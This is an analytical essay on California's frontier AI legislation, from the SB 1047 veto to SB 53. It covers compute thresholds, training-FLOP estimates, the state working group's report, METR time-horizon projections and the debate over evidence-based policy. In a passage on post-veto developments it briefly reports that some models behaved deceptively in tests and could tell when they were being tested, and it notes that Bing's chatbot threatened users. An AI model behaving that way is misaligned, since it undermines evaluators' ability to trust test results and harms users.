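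The August amendments adopted many of Anthropic's suggestions, including removing the Frontier Model Division. In a second letter, to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the new text as about halfway between the original bill and the one it had asked for. It wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain of this. It also said the compliance burden seemed feasible for a company like itself.

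Anthropic still objected on practical grounds that the bill required cloud providers to check their customers, gave developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of the 15 days Anthropic wanted, and protected whistleblowers too broadly. Its other concerns arose because the science was young. The attorney general could still seek an injunction before any harm occurred, and auditors would have had to measure compliance with a standard as open-ended as "reasonable care". Anthropic thought the audits could work well or miss the core safety questions, depending on how the state handled them.

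In its August letter, Anthropic also used the immaturity of the science as an argument for a law. Because best practices were still a matter of research, it said, the state should avoid detailed rules but had good reason to push companies to invest in that research. A law that required a protocol, and let courts consider its quality, would give them an incentive to do so. Lofgren and the trade groups had treated better tests as a precondition for the law, but on Anthropic's account the law might bring them sooner.

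In its August 2024 letter, Anthropic warned of serious misuse in one to three years and suggested that best practices might be settled enough for detailed rules in two to three. By these estimates, misuse could have begun as early as August 2025, while the science would not have been ready for prescriptive rules before August 2026. The estimates were loose and came from a company that the law would have covered. But if they were roughly right, a state that waited for the science to mature risked regulating a year after serious misuse began. Anthropic concluded that the answer was to pass an adaptable law before the science settled.

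### Which objections still applied after August?

Opponents continued to object after the bill was amended. Lofgren and Eshoo credited its author with "great improvements", but still saw no sound evidentiary basis for its core functions. On 30 August, SIIA and the Consumer Technology Association (CTA) asked Newsom to veto the bill, arguing that no standards existed to measure the risks of frontier models (SIIA and CTA 2024). They said the bill assumed developers could "assure the safety of their models", a criticism that fitted the earlier standard of "reasonable assurance" better than the "reasonable care" standard that had replaced it. In its *Statement on SB 1047* (2024), Mozilla still warned of serious harm to open source.

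| Objection | Draft of early August | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| No agreed tests for critical harm | Applied | Applied |
| Juries might judge "reasonable" in hindsight | Applied | Applied |
| Developers might stop publishing open models | Applied | Applied, with more protection for small-scale fine-tuning |
| Civil penalties before any harm | Applied | Mostly gone; injunctions remained |
| A new regulator with wide powers | Applied | Partly; an existing agency and a nine-member board took over some tasks |
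| Perjury | Applied to lies, not to honest mistakes | Gone |
| Developers must obey unwritten NIST guidance | Did not apply | Did not apply |
| Kill switch for downloaded copies | Did not apply | Did not apply |

The amendments removed the most alarming penalties but left the scientific objection in place, because no amendment could create a reliable test. The lower standard of "reasonable care" weakened the objection, since a company can act carefully with the methods available even when it cannot measure a risk well.

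The remaining objection was strongest against the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, particularly for open models, whose safeguards users could remove. It was weak against the duties to publish a safety protocol, report incidents and not retaliate against whistleblowers, because none of these required a proven test of what a model could do. Lofgren and Eshoo supported the whistleblower protections and called the new public reporting requirements "a positive change".

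## Was model size the wrong test for which models to regulate?

Newsom objected to sorting models by size because he predicted that smaller, specialized models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than larger ones. If he was right, the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have put duties on some of the wrong developers.

One well-known case supports him. In 2022, researchers changed the goal of an AI system built to design drugs, making it seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within six hours it had proposed 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents, according to the September analysis of SB 53 by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). A specialized system like that needs only a tiny fraction of 10²⁶ operations. But it produced a list of molecules, not a weapon, and the researchers were already experts. The committee was more worried that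 a general-purpose model could guide someone without expertise through the whole process.

A defender of the threshold can accept the example and still reject Newsom's conclusion. A threshold determines which developers must check their models for danger, without certifying other models as safe. SB 1047's duties were "cumulative" with those under other laws, according to the bill text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). Someone injured by a smaller model could therefore still have sued its maker. Federal law similarly puts banks with at least $250 billion in assets under closer supervision, and few people conclude from this that smaller banks cannot fail.

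That reply addresses the "false sense of security" but not the models the threshold would miss. The bill would not have required developers to test models below the threshold, so a dangerous small model could have reached the public before anyone tested it. How often that would happen depends on how closely a model's capabilities correspond to the amount of computation used to train it.

### Counting the operations

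Anyone who knows two facts about a language model can estimate its training computation:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, or word fragment, that a model processes, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, then about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, calls this the standard approximation and uses it to compare open models.

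Llama 3.1 405B was Meta's largest openly released model when the Legislature voted on SB 1047. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that it had 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which matches the figure in the paper. Meta could have used two and a half times as much computation and still stayed under the threshold.

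The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. It is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that it sends each token through only some of its parameters. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Estimates of training compute usually count only the active parameters, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-V3.

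| Model | Parameters active per token | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Share of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | about 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 0.7% |

A model's size can mean its number of parameters or the amount of computation used to train it, and SB 1047 used training computation. The two measures can rank models differently. DeepSeek-V3 has more parameters than Llama 3.1 405B, but DeepSeek used less than a tenth as much computation to train it.

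SB 1047 would have covered a model only if the computation used to train it also cost more than $100 million. DeepSeek put its own cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 an hour for each chip and leaving out earlier research and experiments. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations would have cost roughly $160 million, so the bill's two conditions were fairly well matched in late 2024. But computing gets cheaper, and if the price per operation had fallen by about 40 percent, a developer could have passed 10²⁶ operations for less than $100 million, and the bill would not have covered the model.

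### How quickly cheaper models caught up

DeepSeek-V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1 405B and at least equaled it on two tests, with less than a tenth of the computation. On MMLU-Pro, which tests academic knowledge and reasoning, DeepSeek reported 75.9, and Meta had reported 73.3 for Llama. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the scores were 59.1 and 51.1. Each company ran its own tests, so small gaps mean little, and neither test measures whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

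Much smaller models improved too. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* compares the 8-billion-parameter Llama with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. Llama scored higher on competition mathematics (51.9 to 43.1) and on a programming test (72.6 to 68.0), and slightly lower on one test of general knowledge. Meta had trained it with less than one percent of the computation that SB 1047 set as its threshold.

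The same table contains good evidence in favor of the threshold. On the mathematics test where the 8-billion-parameter model scored 51.9, the 405-billion-parameter version scored 73.8. The Llama Team had expected this, because larger models trained by the same procedure generally do better. Training computation is a fair guide to which models are most capable when one company builds them in the same way at the same time, but a poor one across companies and years, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from each operation.

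The computation used to train the largest models was also growing fast. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited a projection that some models would use about 100 times as much training computation in 2026 as in 2023, and 10,000 times as much by 2030. The first figure implies growth of more than fourfold a year. At that pace, a developer starting from Llama's total would have passed 10²⁶ operations in about eight months.

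A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more large models, including some that have become ordinary, and misses capable models that cost less to train. Raising the threshold fixes the first problem but makes the second worse.

### Models that compute more when they answer

Reasoning models made the second problem harder. These models write out many intermediate steps before answering, and they often do better on difficult questions when they can write more. OpenAI released an early version of o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, less than three weeks before the veto. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models, describes as matching o1's reasoning at a much lower training cost.

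A model does not adjust its parameters when it generates text, so each token takes about two operations per active parameter, compared with six during training. For a model with 37 billion active parameters, that is about 7.4 × 10¹⁰ operations per token, or 3.7 × 10¹³ for a short answer of 500 tokens. If the model first writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning, the total rises about fortyfold. The extra reasoning does not change the training computation, which was the only computation SB 1047 counted in deciding whether it covered a model.

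Reasoning models also complicated the count of computing power used in training. Developers improve a model's reasoning partly through reinforcement learning, in which they reward the model for good results after the main training run. All such later training took 5,000 of DeepSeek-V3's 2.8 million chip-hours, too little to matter, but the share can be much larger for models built around reasoning. SB 1047's separate threshold for fine-tuning applied only to models that the bill already covered.

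The compute behind distillation is even harder to count. A developer who distills a model trains it on the output of a more capable model. DeepSeek did this when it used an R1-series model to teach DeepSeek-V3 to reason. The estimate of 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations leaves out whatever compute DeepSeek used for the R1-series model.

None of this made training computation irrelevant, since DeepSeek built R1 on a large and already capable model. But a law that relied on a computation threshold could miss some of the world's most capable models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), published in June 2025 by the working group that Newsom had convened, listed eight noteworthy frontier models as of that March. The list included R1 and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. Even if Alibaba had trained QwQ-32B on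 36 trillion tokens, the amount it later used for Qwen3-8B, the main run would have taken only about 7 × 10²⁴ operations. At least two of the eight models were probably far below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

Newsom was partly right about smaller models, though not quite for the reason he gave. The models that fell below the threshold soon after the veto were general-purpose ones that had become cheaper to train, and specialized models were a separate problem.

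### What the working group advised

Bommasani and colleagues devoted a chapter of their report to which developers a law should cover. They distinguished four kinds of threshold, based on the developer (such as its revenue or number of employees), the resources used to make the model (including computation), the model itself (such as how well it finds flaws in software), and the model's impact (such as how many businesses use it). They advised lawmakers to choose a threshold that suits their purpose, such as revenue to spare startups or capability to prevent misuse.

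They also named three practical considerations that can override this. The first is how early the answer can be known. A developer can estimate its computation before training starts, but it learns what the model can do only after training, and who uses the model only after release. The second is whether people agree on how to measure the quantity, and the third is whether outsiders can verify it. They pointed to an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, and very few had complied.

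Much of SB 1047's design reflects the need for developers to know early whether its duties applied to them. The bill would have required a safety protocol and strong cybersecurity before training began. A developer could have determined whether it owed those duties by estimating the computation training would use, but not by testing the finished model, which would not yet have existed.

Bommasani and colleagues nevertheless concluded that lawmakers should not use training computation alone. Different types of model need very different amounts of it, and any fixed threshold goes out of date as algorithms improve. Training computation also doesn't indicate how widely people will use a model. They added newer objections to these older ones. Models increasingly use computation when answering, and it is difficult to account for distillation and for training data generated by other models. They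 strengthened this criticism after receiving more than 60 comments on their March 2025 draft. Some commenters had called compute thresholds useful and necessary and others had wanted a firmer dismissal, but everyone who raised the subject agreed that the thresholds had significant flaws.

The alternatives to model size also had problems. Tests of dangerous capabilities fit the purpose best, but it was unclear which tests could be trusted, a problem Lofgren had raised in 2024. Tests based on use are hard to apply to open models, because their developers may not know who is using them. Bommasani and colleagues thought tests based on company size were generally undesirable, because a small company can build a very influential model, as DeepSeek had, while a large company in another industry might only be experimenting with AI.

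They concluded that computation, if lawmakers used it at all, might work best as an "initial filter", an easy way to pick out developers for a closer look. SB 1047 came fairly close to this, because its ban on release depended on a model's risk as well as the threshold. But the bill would also have imposed audits and other standing duties on every developer the filter caught, whatever the risk assessment found. The report does not discuss this structure. It mentions the threshold only as a $100 million cost test and leaves out the 10²⁶ operations.

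Their firmest advice was to let lawmakers replace the metric itself as well as adjust the threshold. They cited the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. That threshold would have covered Llama 3.1 405B but not DeepSeek-V3. European regulators can also consider a model's capabilities, training data and number of users, and a scientific panel can alert them to a model that poses systemic risk but falls below the threshold.

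### The threshold that SB 53 kept

Three months later the Legislature passed SB 53 with SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Inside Global Tech noted that the figure mirrored the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The federal government had rescinded that order by the time Newsom signed SB 53.

The rest of the coverage test did change. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places its basic duties on any developer that trains a frontier model or starts a training run it intends to take past the threshold. The heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only if the developer and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

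| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Money | Computation must cost more than $100 million | Revenue above $500 million triggers heavier duties |
| Kind of model | Any AI model | Only general-purpose foundation models |
| Training after the main run | Separate test, for covered models only | Counts toward the same total |
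| Yearly update | Agency sets new compute thresholds by regulation | Department of Technology advises the Legislature |
| What the update can reach | The compute figures only | The whole definition, including the metric |

Some of these changes were improvements. SB 53 counts the computation used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training run, which suits reasoning models better. It also has no minimum training cost, so falling prices cannot exempt a model. However, the law does not mention computation spent on a teacher model, and it does not count computation used to answer queries.

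The revenue test is a developer-level test, the kind that Bommasani and colleagues had generally advised against. Their objection about large companies from other industries does not apply, because such a company has no duties under SB 53 unless it trains a frontier model. Their objection about startups does apply, because a startup with little revenue could train one of the most powerful models in the world and have only the basic duties until the year after its revenue passed $500 million. Lawmakers chose that result to protect startups, and the working group had accepted revenue as a reasonable way to do so.

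Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it left out smaller models, but he later signed SB 53, which leaves out more of them. SB 53 defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A specialized model for designing molecules therefore falls outside the law however much computation its developer uses, whereas SB 1047 would have covered it above the threshold. The Legislature acknowledged this gap in the bill's findings, saying that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may in future pose "significant catastrophic risk" and that more legislation may then be needed.

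Lawmakers had considered a wider test. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version of SB 53 covered some foundation models below the compute threshold, set the revenue threshold at $100 million, and let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. Late amendments removed all three provisions to address opponents' concerns. The same analysis names DeepSeek's R1 as an example of a modern frontier model, although R1 very probably falls below the compute threshold in the bill the committee was analyzing.

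The extra year did not produce a better compute threshold, and it left California with less power to change the one it had. SB 1047 would have required an agency to set new thresholds by binding regulation. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology can recommend a different measure, including one based on what models can do, but the change takes effect only if the Legislature acts. Bommasani and colleagues had asked for a mechanism that could change both the threshold and the metric. The department must at least weigh considerations much like theirs: whether developers can know in advance that the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check it.

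The delay gave lawmakers better information. In September 2024, critics of compute thresholds had to rely mostly on predictions. By the following summer, lawmakers had DeepSeek's models and the working group's chapter to consider, and they used this knowledge to refine how the law counts training. But a legislature could have amended SB 1047 to count reinforcement learning, drop the cost floor and add a revenue tier without waiting for a study.

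### Did anyone adopt the veto's own test?

SB 53 did not adopt the test Newsom preferred in his veto message, which was whether a system is deployed in a high-risk environment, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. A developer must publish a frontier model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them, but it has the same duties whether the model only writes advertising copy or helps to run a hospital.

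States have put tests of this kind into other laws. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) described bills on frontier models and bills on high-risk applications as parallel efforts. The second group covers uses such as companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions. Colorado, for example, placed a duty of care on both developers and deployers of certain AI systems. Some commenters on the working group's draft wanted regulation by use, but the group treated the subject as outside its assignment.

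The separation makes sense. If an employer uses a model to screen job applicants, the danger comes from that use, and the employer knows about it. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon can ask an ordinary chatbot at home, in a setting that no regulator would call high-risk. The developer does not choose that use and may never learn of it. A law that applied only to models used in high-risk settings would have missed many of the harms that SB 1047 was meant to prevent. For those harms, even a flawed test of the model was a better guide to the danger than a test of where people use it.

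## What is an empirical trajectory analysis, and did California get one?

Taken literally, an empirical trajectory analysis would measure something about AI systems at several dates, estimate how fast it was changing, and project it forward with a margin of error. To guide a law, it would also have to connect the projection to some harm. Newsom asked for one in September 2024 without saying what it should contain. On 17 June 2025, California received the working group's report by Bommasani and colleagues, which surveyed evidence and historical precedents but made no forecast of its own.

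### The assignment

The experts' assignment seems to have changed. On the day of the veto, Newsom said in a statement to Axios and other outlets that their work would focus on developing a trajectory analysis. Bommasani and colleagues recorded a broader request, for a report that would help California support the use and governance of generative AI and develop guardrails against "material risks". Their account does not mention a trajectory analysis, and if the experts understood their job this way, they had no particular reason to produce one.

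Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, so the bill's supporters could reasonably have feared a report written to justify the veto. But the group sent its draft to reviewers on both sides of the debate, including Yoshua Bengio and Lawrence Lessig, who had signed the professors' letter for the bill, and Ion Stoica, who had warned against it.

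The group published the draft on 18 March 2025 and invited comments. Universities, companies and nonprofit groups each sent at least a quarter of the 60 or more replies. The final version added new evidence of risk and covered in more detail how companies use their own models internally. It did not cover AI's effects on jobs or the environmental impact of data centers, and it took no position on any bill.

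### Evidence before the harm

Bommasani and colleagues started from the evidence dilemma, a concept from an international AI safety report that Bengio led with 96 experts. Bengio and the experts warned that early measures might prove unnecessary, but that waiting could make mitigation impossible if capabilities jumped suddenly. The dilemma does not include the probability of either mistake, so identifying it does not settle whether to act early or wait.

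The working group responded partly by widening what counts as evidence. Medicine can rely on randomized trials, but the group thought the science of AI was too immature for a comparable standard. In addition to observed harm, it therefore accepted modeling, simulation, historical cases and adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The group wrote that people can predict a nuclear weapon would cause extensive harm without watching one explode.

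Nuclear weapons are easier to predict than AI, because physicists understand bombs far better than anyone understands how a new model will behave. The group's history of the energy industry is a closer comparison. Researchers at ExxonMobil projected global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections uncertain. The researchers' projections were good evidence long before most of the damage occurred, but the public did not have them.

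This answers the opponents of SB 1047 who had dismissed the mass-casualty harms it addressed as theoretical, because a theoretical harm can still have evidence behind it. But the group also told lawmakers to focus on "marginal risk", the danger AI adds beyond what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. A company that warns of a dangerous model would therefore still have to show that the model adds to the risk from those tools.

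### Rules that produce evidence

The group also recommended laws that would generate the missing evidence. It thought developers knew the most about their own models but published too little of what they knew. Bommasani and colleagues noted that in a 2024 transparency index, major developers scored an average of 31 percent for disclosing how they reduced risks and 15 percent for disclosing their models' effects on society.

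The group proposed that developers publish more about their safety practices, security and testing before release. Outside researchers would get a safe harbor, a legal protection for testing models in good faith, because many companies' terms of service let them ban or sue people who look for flaws. Whistleblower protections would cover reports of some conduct that was dangerous but legal. Developers would have to report harmful events, and users could also report them, through a system similar to those for aviation accidents and reactions to vaccines. The group wanted a narrow definition of a reportable event at first, so that serious reports would not get lost among trivial ones.

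These rules are useful even if the feared risks are exaggerated, because good disclosure and incident data should help show that. The evidence dilemma is therefore much weaker for a rule that requires information than for one that prohibits a product. The group also argued that information requirements could be cheap, since companies already produced much of the information for their own use.

### How long does a policy window stay open?

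Bommasani and colleagues wrote that "policy windows do not remain open indefinitely" and used the early internet as their main example. In 1988 a graduate student released a program meant only to count the machines on the internet, but it spread beyond his control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. Researchers had known of such weaknesses for years, but policymakers dealt with incidents one by one, and by the time the internet became commercial, its insecure design was too entrenched to replace.

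The comparison has limits, and the group acknowledged some of them. Developers can test an AI model in isolation and have more control over its deployment than the internet's designers had. A company can also withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, so the comparison fits openly released models better.

The group did not estimate how long California had to act. It contrasted AI with seat belts, which Volvo introduced in their modern form in 1959 and the federal government required in 1968, and said that society had only "a fraction of the time" for AI. That could mean one year or five. The warning supports acting soon, but it does not show that a nine-month study was too long or that California had a chance to act in 2024 that would end by a particular date. The group also made its warning conditional, saying that inaction would be extremely harmful if the people who feared the most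 extreme risks were right, and it was uncertain whether they were.

### What had changed since the veto

The section of the report closest to a trajectory analysis describes developments after September 2024. Models had improved quickly, largely because developers had learned to use more computation when a model answers. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, had also improved, although Bommasani and colleagues called the evidence for the agents' practical value uneven.

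Evidence of dangerous capabilities had also grown. In February 2025 Anthropic saw a "substantial probability" that its next model might need its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, which it reserved for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. In May it added such safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI wrote in April that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and Google said that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's o3 model had also outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists.

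Some models had behaved deceptively in tests, and many could detect when they were being tested, which makes reassuring results harder to trust. The group considered these effects benign for the time being.

Most of these warnings came from the companies' own reports and were based on tests and thresholds each company had chosen. They were also before-and-after observations, which can show the direction of change but don't measure its speed. A model that beats virologists at answering questions may still be unable to guide a novice through laboratory work.

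Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's April warning both came after the March draft, so the evidence changed while the group was still revising its text. This matters for the argument about waiting because a single analysis, completed before a law was written, would have been out of date when the law took effect. California needed an analysis it could repeat, whatever Newsom meant by "empirical trajectory analysis."

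### Did the group make a forecast?

Bommasani and colleagues reported other people's forecasts. OpenAI expected to cross its threshold for high biological risk "in the near future", and Google thought a revised model might reach its critical level for cyberattacks within a few months. The group also repeated estimates that developers were increasing training computation about fourfold a year and training data two and a half times. It did not convert these trends in model inputs into predictions of what future models could do.

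It reported that experts disagreed over whether capabilities would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, and that some evidence supported each view. Some experts expected the less established risks, such as biological attacks or loss of human control, to be decades away, while others expected them to be a few months away. A legislator could not have used these findings to decide whether to act in 2025 or in 2035.

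The group had good reasons for restraint. It described the methods for testing AI systems as "nascent and ad hoc", and a confident projection based on poor tests could have misled lawmakers more than an account of the disagreement. The group gave Newsom what he asked for if he meant a broad review of where the evidence pointed, but not if he meant a measured trend with a projection and an error range.

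### A trajectory analysis, worked through

Someone could have attempted a projection in March 2025, when METR, a research organization that tests what AI systems can do on their own, released the data for one. The data give each model's 50 percent time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines by how long a task takes a human expert. A model with a one-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert an hour, though the model may need only a few minutes.

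METR gives a model more than 200 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records which ones it completes. It then fits a curve to the results, which can be written as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. If horizons double at a steady rate, the projection is:

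future horizon = present horizon × 2^(days elapsed / doubling time)

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put its time horizon at 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 346 days later. In METR's first published trend, horizons doubled about every seven months, taken here as 207 days. The 2026 update showed faster doubling for recent models.

| Doubling time | Models behind the estimate | Predicted horizon in February 2026 |
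|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 2019 to early 2025 | 3.2 hours |
| 131 days | 2023 to late 2025 | 6.2 hours |
| 89 days | 2024 to late 2025 | 14.8 hours |

The measured time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was 11 hours and 59 minutes, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The slowest trend gave a figure that was too low by a factor of almost four, and the fastest gave one that was too high by about a quarter.

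The fastest trend appears to be the most accurate, but METR calculated its 89-day rate with hindsight, in January 2026, from models that included Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. An analyst working for California in early 2025 would probably have used the seven-month trend and told the governor to expect a horizon of about three hours. That analysis would have been careful and empirical, but it would have badly underestimated the pace of change.

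### A ruler that changed length

METR also changed its methods between these figures. It expanded its task set from 170 to 228, revised many of the old tasks and switched testing software. Together, these changes raised its estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 56 minutes to 60.

In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake that had made its fitted curves too shallow. METR reported that the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent and affected earlier models less. The 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 includes the correction, while the 60-minute figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet predates it. The changes are small compared with the twelvefold increase between those two models, but large enough to affect which doubling time fits best.

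The choice of tasks matters more, because a few tasks can change the result a lot. About 15 percent of METR's tasks are public, so a developer could have trained a model on them. When METR excluded those tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell to 7 hours and 11 minutes, and the 131-day trend would have been the closest of the three. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks. METR suspected that the model was just very good at a handful of them.

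The fitted curve can give odd results near the top of the range. When METR recalculated as if Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the better record let the curve drop more steeply. The lengths of the longest tasks were also the least certain. Only 5 of the 31 tasks estimated at eight hours or more had a time from a person who had completed them.

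By May 2026, METR was warning that its current tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A METR staff member wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the trend from 2019 through 2025 implied a horizon somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and that their own month-old forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative".

None of these problems erases the trend. One of the measure's main authors, writing for METR (2026), warned against reading much into any single model's score but stood by the long-run rate of improvement. When horizons range from seconds to hours, a twofold error barely changes the slope. The same error matters much more to a legislature that wants to know whether a particular capability will arrive next year or the year after.

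### Why the trend would not have settled the bill

Even if Newsom had known the 12-hour figure on the day of the veto, he would still have had to decide what it meant for the harms in SB 1047. METR mostly measures work on computers, which bears on cyberattacks but much less on biological weapons, because making them also requires materials and laboratory skill. The same METR author noted that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and using it, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

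Whether a 50 percent success rate is good enough also depends on the user. An employer may need 98 percent or more before handing over a job, while 50 percent may be enough for an attacker who can retry easily and without detection. METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so a long time horizon does not mean that a model can replace a professional for that long.

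Even a perfect forecast of dangerous capability would leave out how many people would misuse it, how well other defenses would work, and how much a safety protocol would help. Bommasani and colleagues described a climate study, the Stern Review, that did connect forecasts to a policy decision. The review, which the British government commissioned, estimated that inaction could cost at least 5 percent of economic output a year, and perhaps 20 percent, while reducing emissions would cost about 1 percent. Economists could dispute those estimates, but a government could use them to decide whether to act. The working group offered no similar comparison for AI.

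Rapid progress can also support either side. If capabilities double every three months, someone who fears catastrophe will want a law sooner, while someone who fears bad regulation will say that detailed rules would soon be obsolete. They can agree on the rate of progress and still disagree about which mistake is worse and who should have to prove their case.

### Can a demand for evidence become a reason for inaction?

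A month before the working group's draft, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argued that a high standard of evidence tends to favor inaction and can make the evidence harder to obtain. Developers control much of the relevant information, and without a legal duty to disclose it, they have reasons to keep the worst of it private. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report that others could learn from.

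They thought the available evidence was also skewed in other ways. It is easier to test whether a model can answer an exam question than to measure its effects on society, so harms to society get less attention. A record without accidents can also mislead. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, it had flown nine successful missions, and that record contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. Because those warnings existed before the accident, the example supports the working group's broad definition of evidence.

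Casper and colleagues compared calls for more evidence with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' efforts to delay regulation. They printed unlabeled excerpts from a letter to Newsom by Lofgren and other members of Congress, a doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco, and a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and invited readers to guess which was which. The resemblance is striking, but it does not show that Lofgren was wrong. Asking for more evidence was more reasonable in 2024, when much of the evidence about catastrophic AI risk did not yet exist, than in 1965, when there was already strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer.

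They also treated Newsom as part of this movement, based on a quotation that joined two separate passages of his veto message. Newsom had insisted on "empirical evidence and science", but in the same message he refused to wait for a major catastrophe. He also asked for a trajectory analysis, which would be evidence about the future rather than proof of past harm.

Casper and colleagues' strongest argument distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it, for example by requiring documents, tests or reports. They accepted that weak science can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but thought it was a reason not to postpone process rules, because those would supply the missing information.

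They listed 15 measures that governments could adopt without first agreeing on which risks were real. SB 1047 would have required or permitted at least eight of them in some form, including internal risk assessments, incident reports, whistleblower protection and redacted public copies of safety documents. It would also have let California's courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors, one of the listed measures that none of the seven jurisdictions in their February 2025 survey had enacted or proposed at national or European level.

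Under their distinction, immature science was a fair objection to SB 1047's ban on release, but a reason to adopt most of its process rules. They probably understated the burden of those rules. They argued that process rules are usually much lighter than substantive ones, but opponents of SB 1047 had feared that compulsory audits, which are a process rule, would lock the industry into its methods too early.

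### The reply

Casper and colleagues aimed much of their criticism at *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 proposal by Bommasani, Li and 15 other researchers. They found its milestones, such as a classification of risks and a plan for matching policies to different conditions, too vague for anyone to tell when researchers had met them. Newsom's undefined phrase created the same problem for the bill's supporters. Casper and colleagues also objected that five of the 17 authors, including Li, had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. Those ties are a reason to examine the proposal more carefully, but they do not show that it is wrong.

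The proposal was less demanding than its critics made it sound. The critics themselves quoted it as asking for a "high evidentiary standard" when policymakers pursued "highly committal policy", and it also called for incident reporting and monitoring. Its authors could reply that they never asked for proof before every rule.

Bommasani and Li could develop that position in the working group's report, published four months after the criticism. Bommasani and colleagues recommended "evidence-generating policy", accepted predictions as evidence, and told the same histories of tobacco and oil companies hiding what they knew, but said they were not attributing those companies' motives to AI developers. Some commenters on the draft still objected to the comparison because AI companies had published far more about safety than tobacco companies had.

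All three leaders of the working group and Bommasani also co-wrote a 2025 article in *Science*, *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, which *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) cites. The phrase "evidence-based" therefore remained in use after the dispute, but by June 2025 the two sides agreed on most of what a first law should contain. They had not settled how much evidence would justify a rule that stopped a company from releasing a model. The working group gave no threshold, and Casper and colleagues said only that weak science was a legitimate but not always decisive reason for delay.

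Their agreement on disclosure is awkward for the veto, because the case for making companies reveal what they know rests on how little outsiders know, and outsiders knew less in September 2024 than in June 2025. If a lack of evidence justified disclosure rules after the study, it also justified them before. Newsom could still say that the bill contained a ban on release too, and that he could not sign the disclosure rules without it.

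## How did SB 53 answer the veto?

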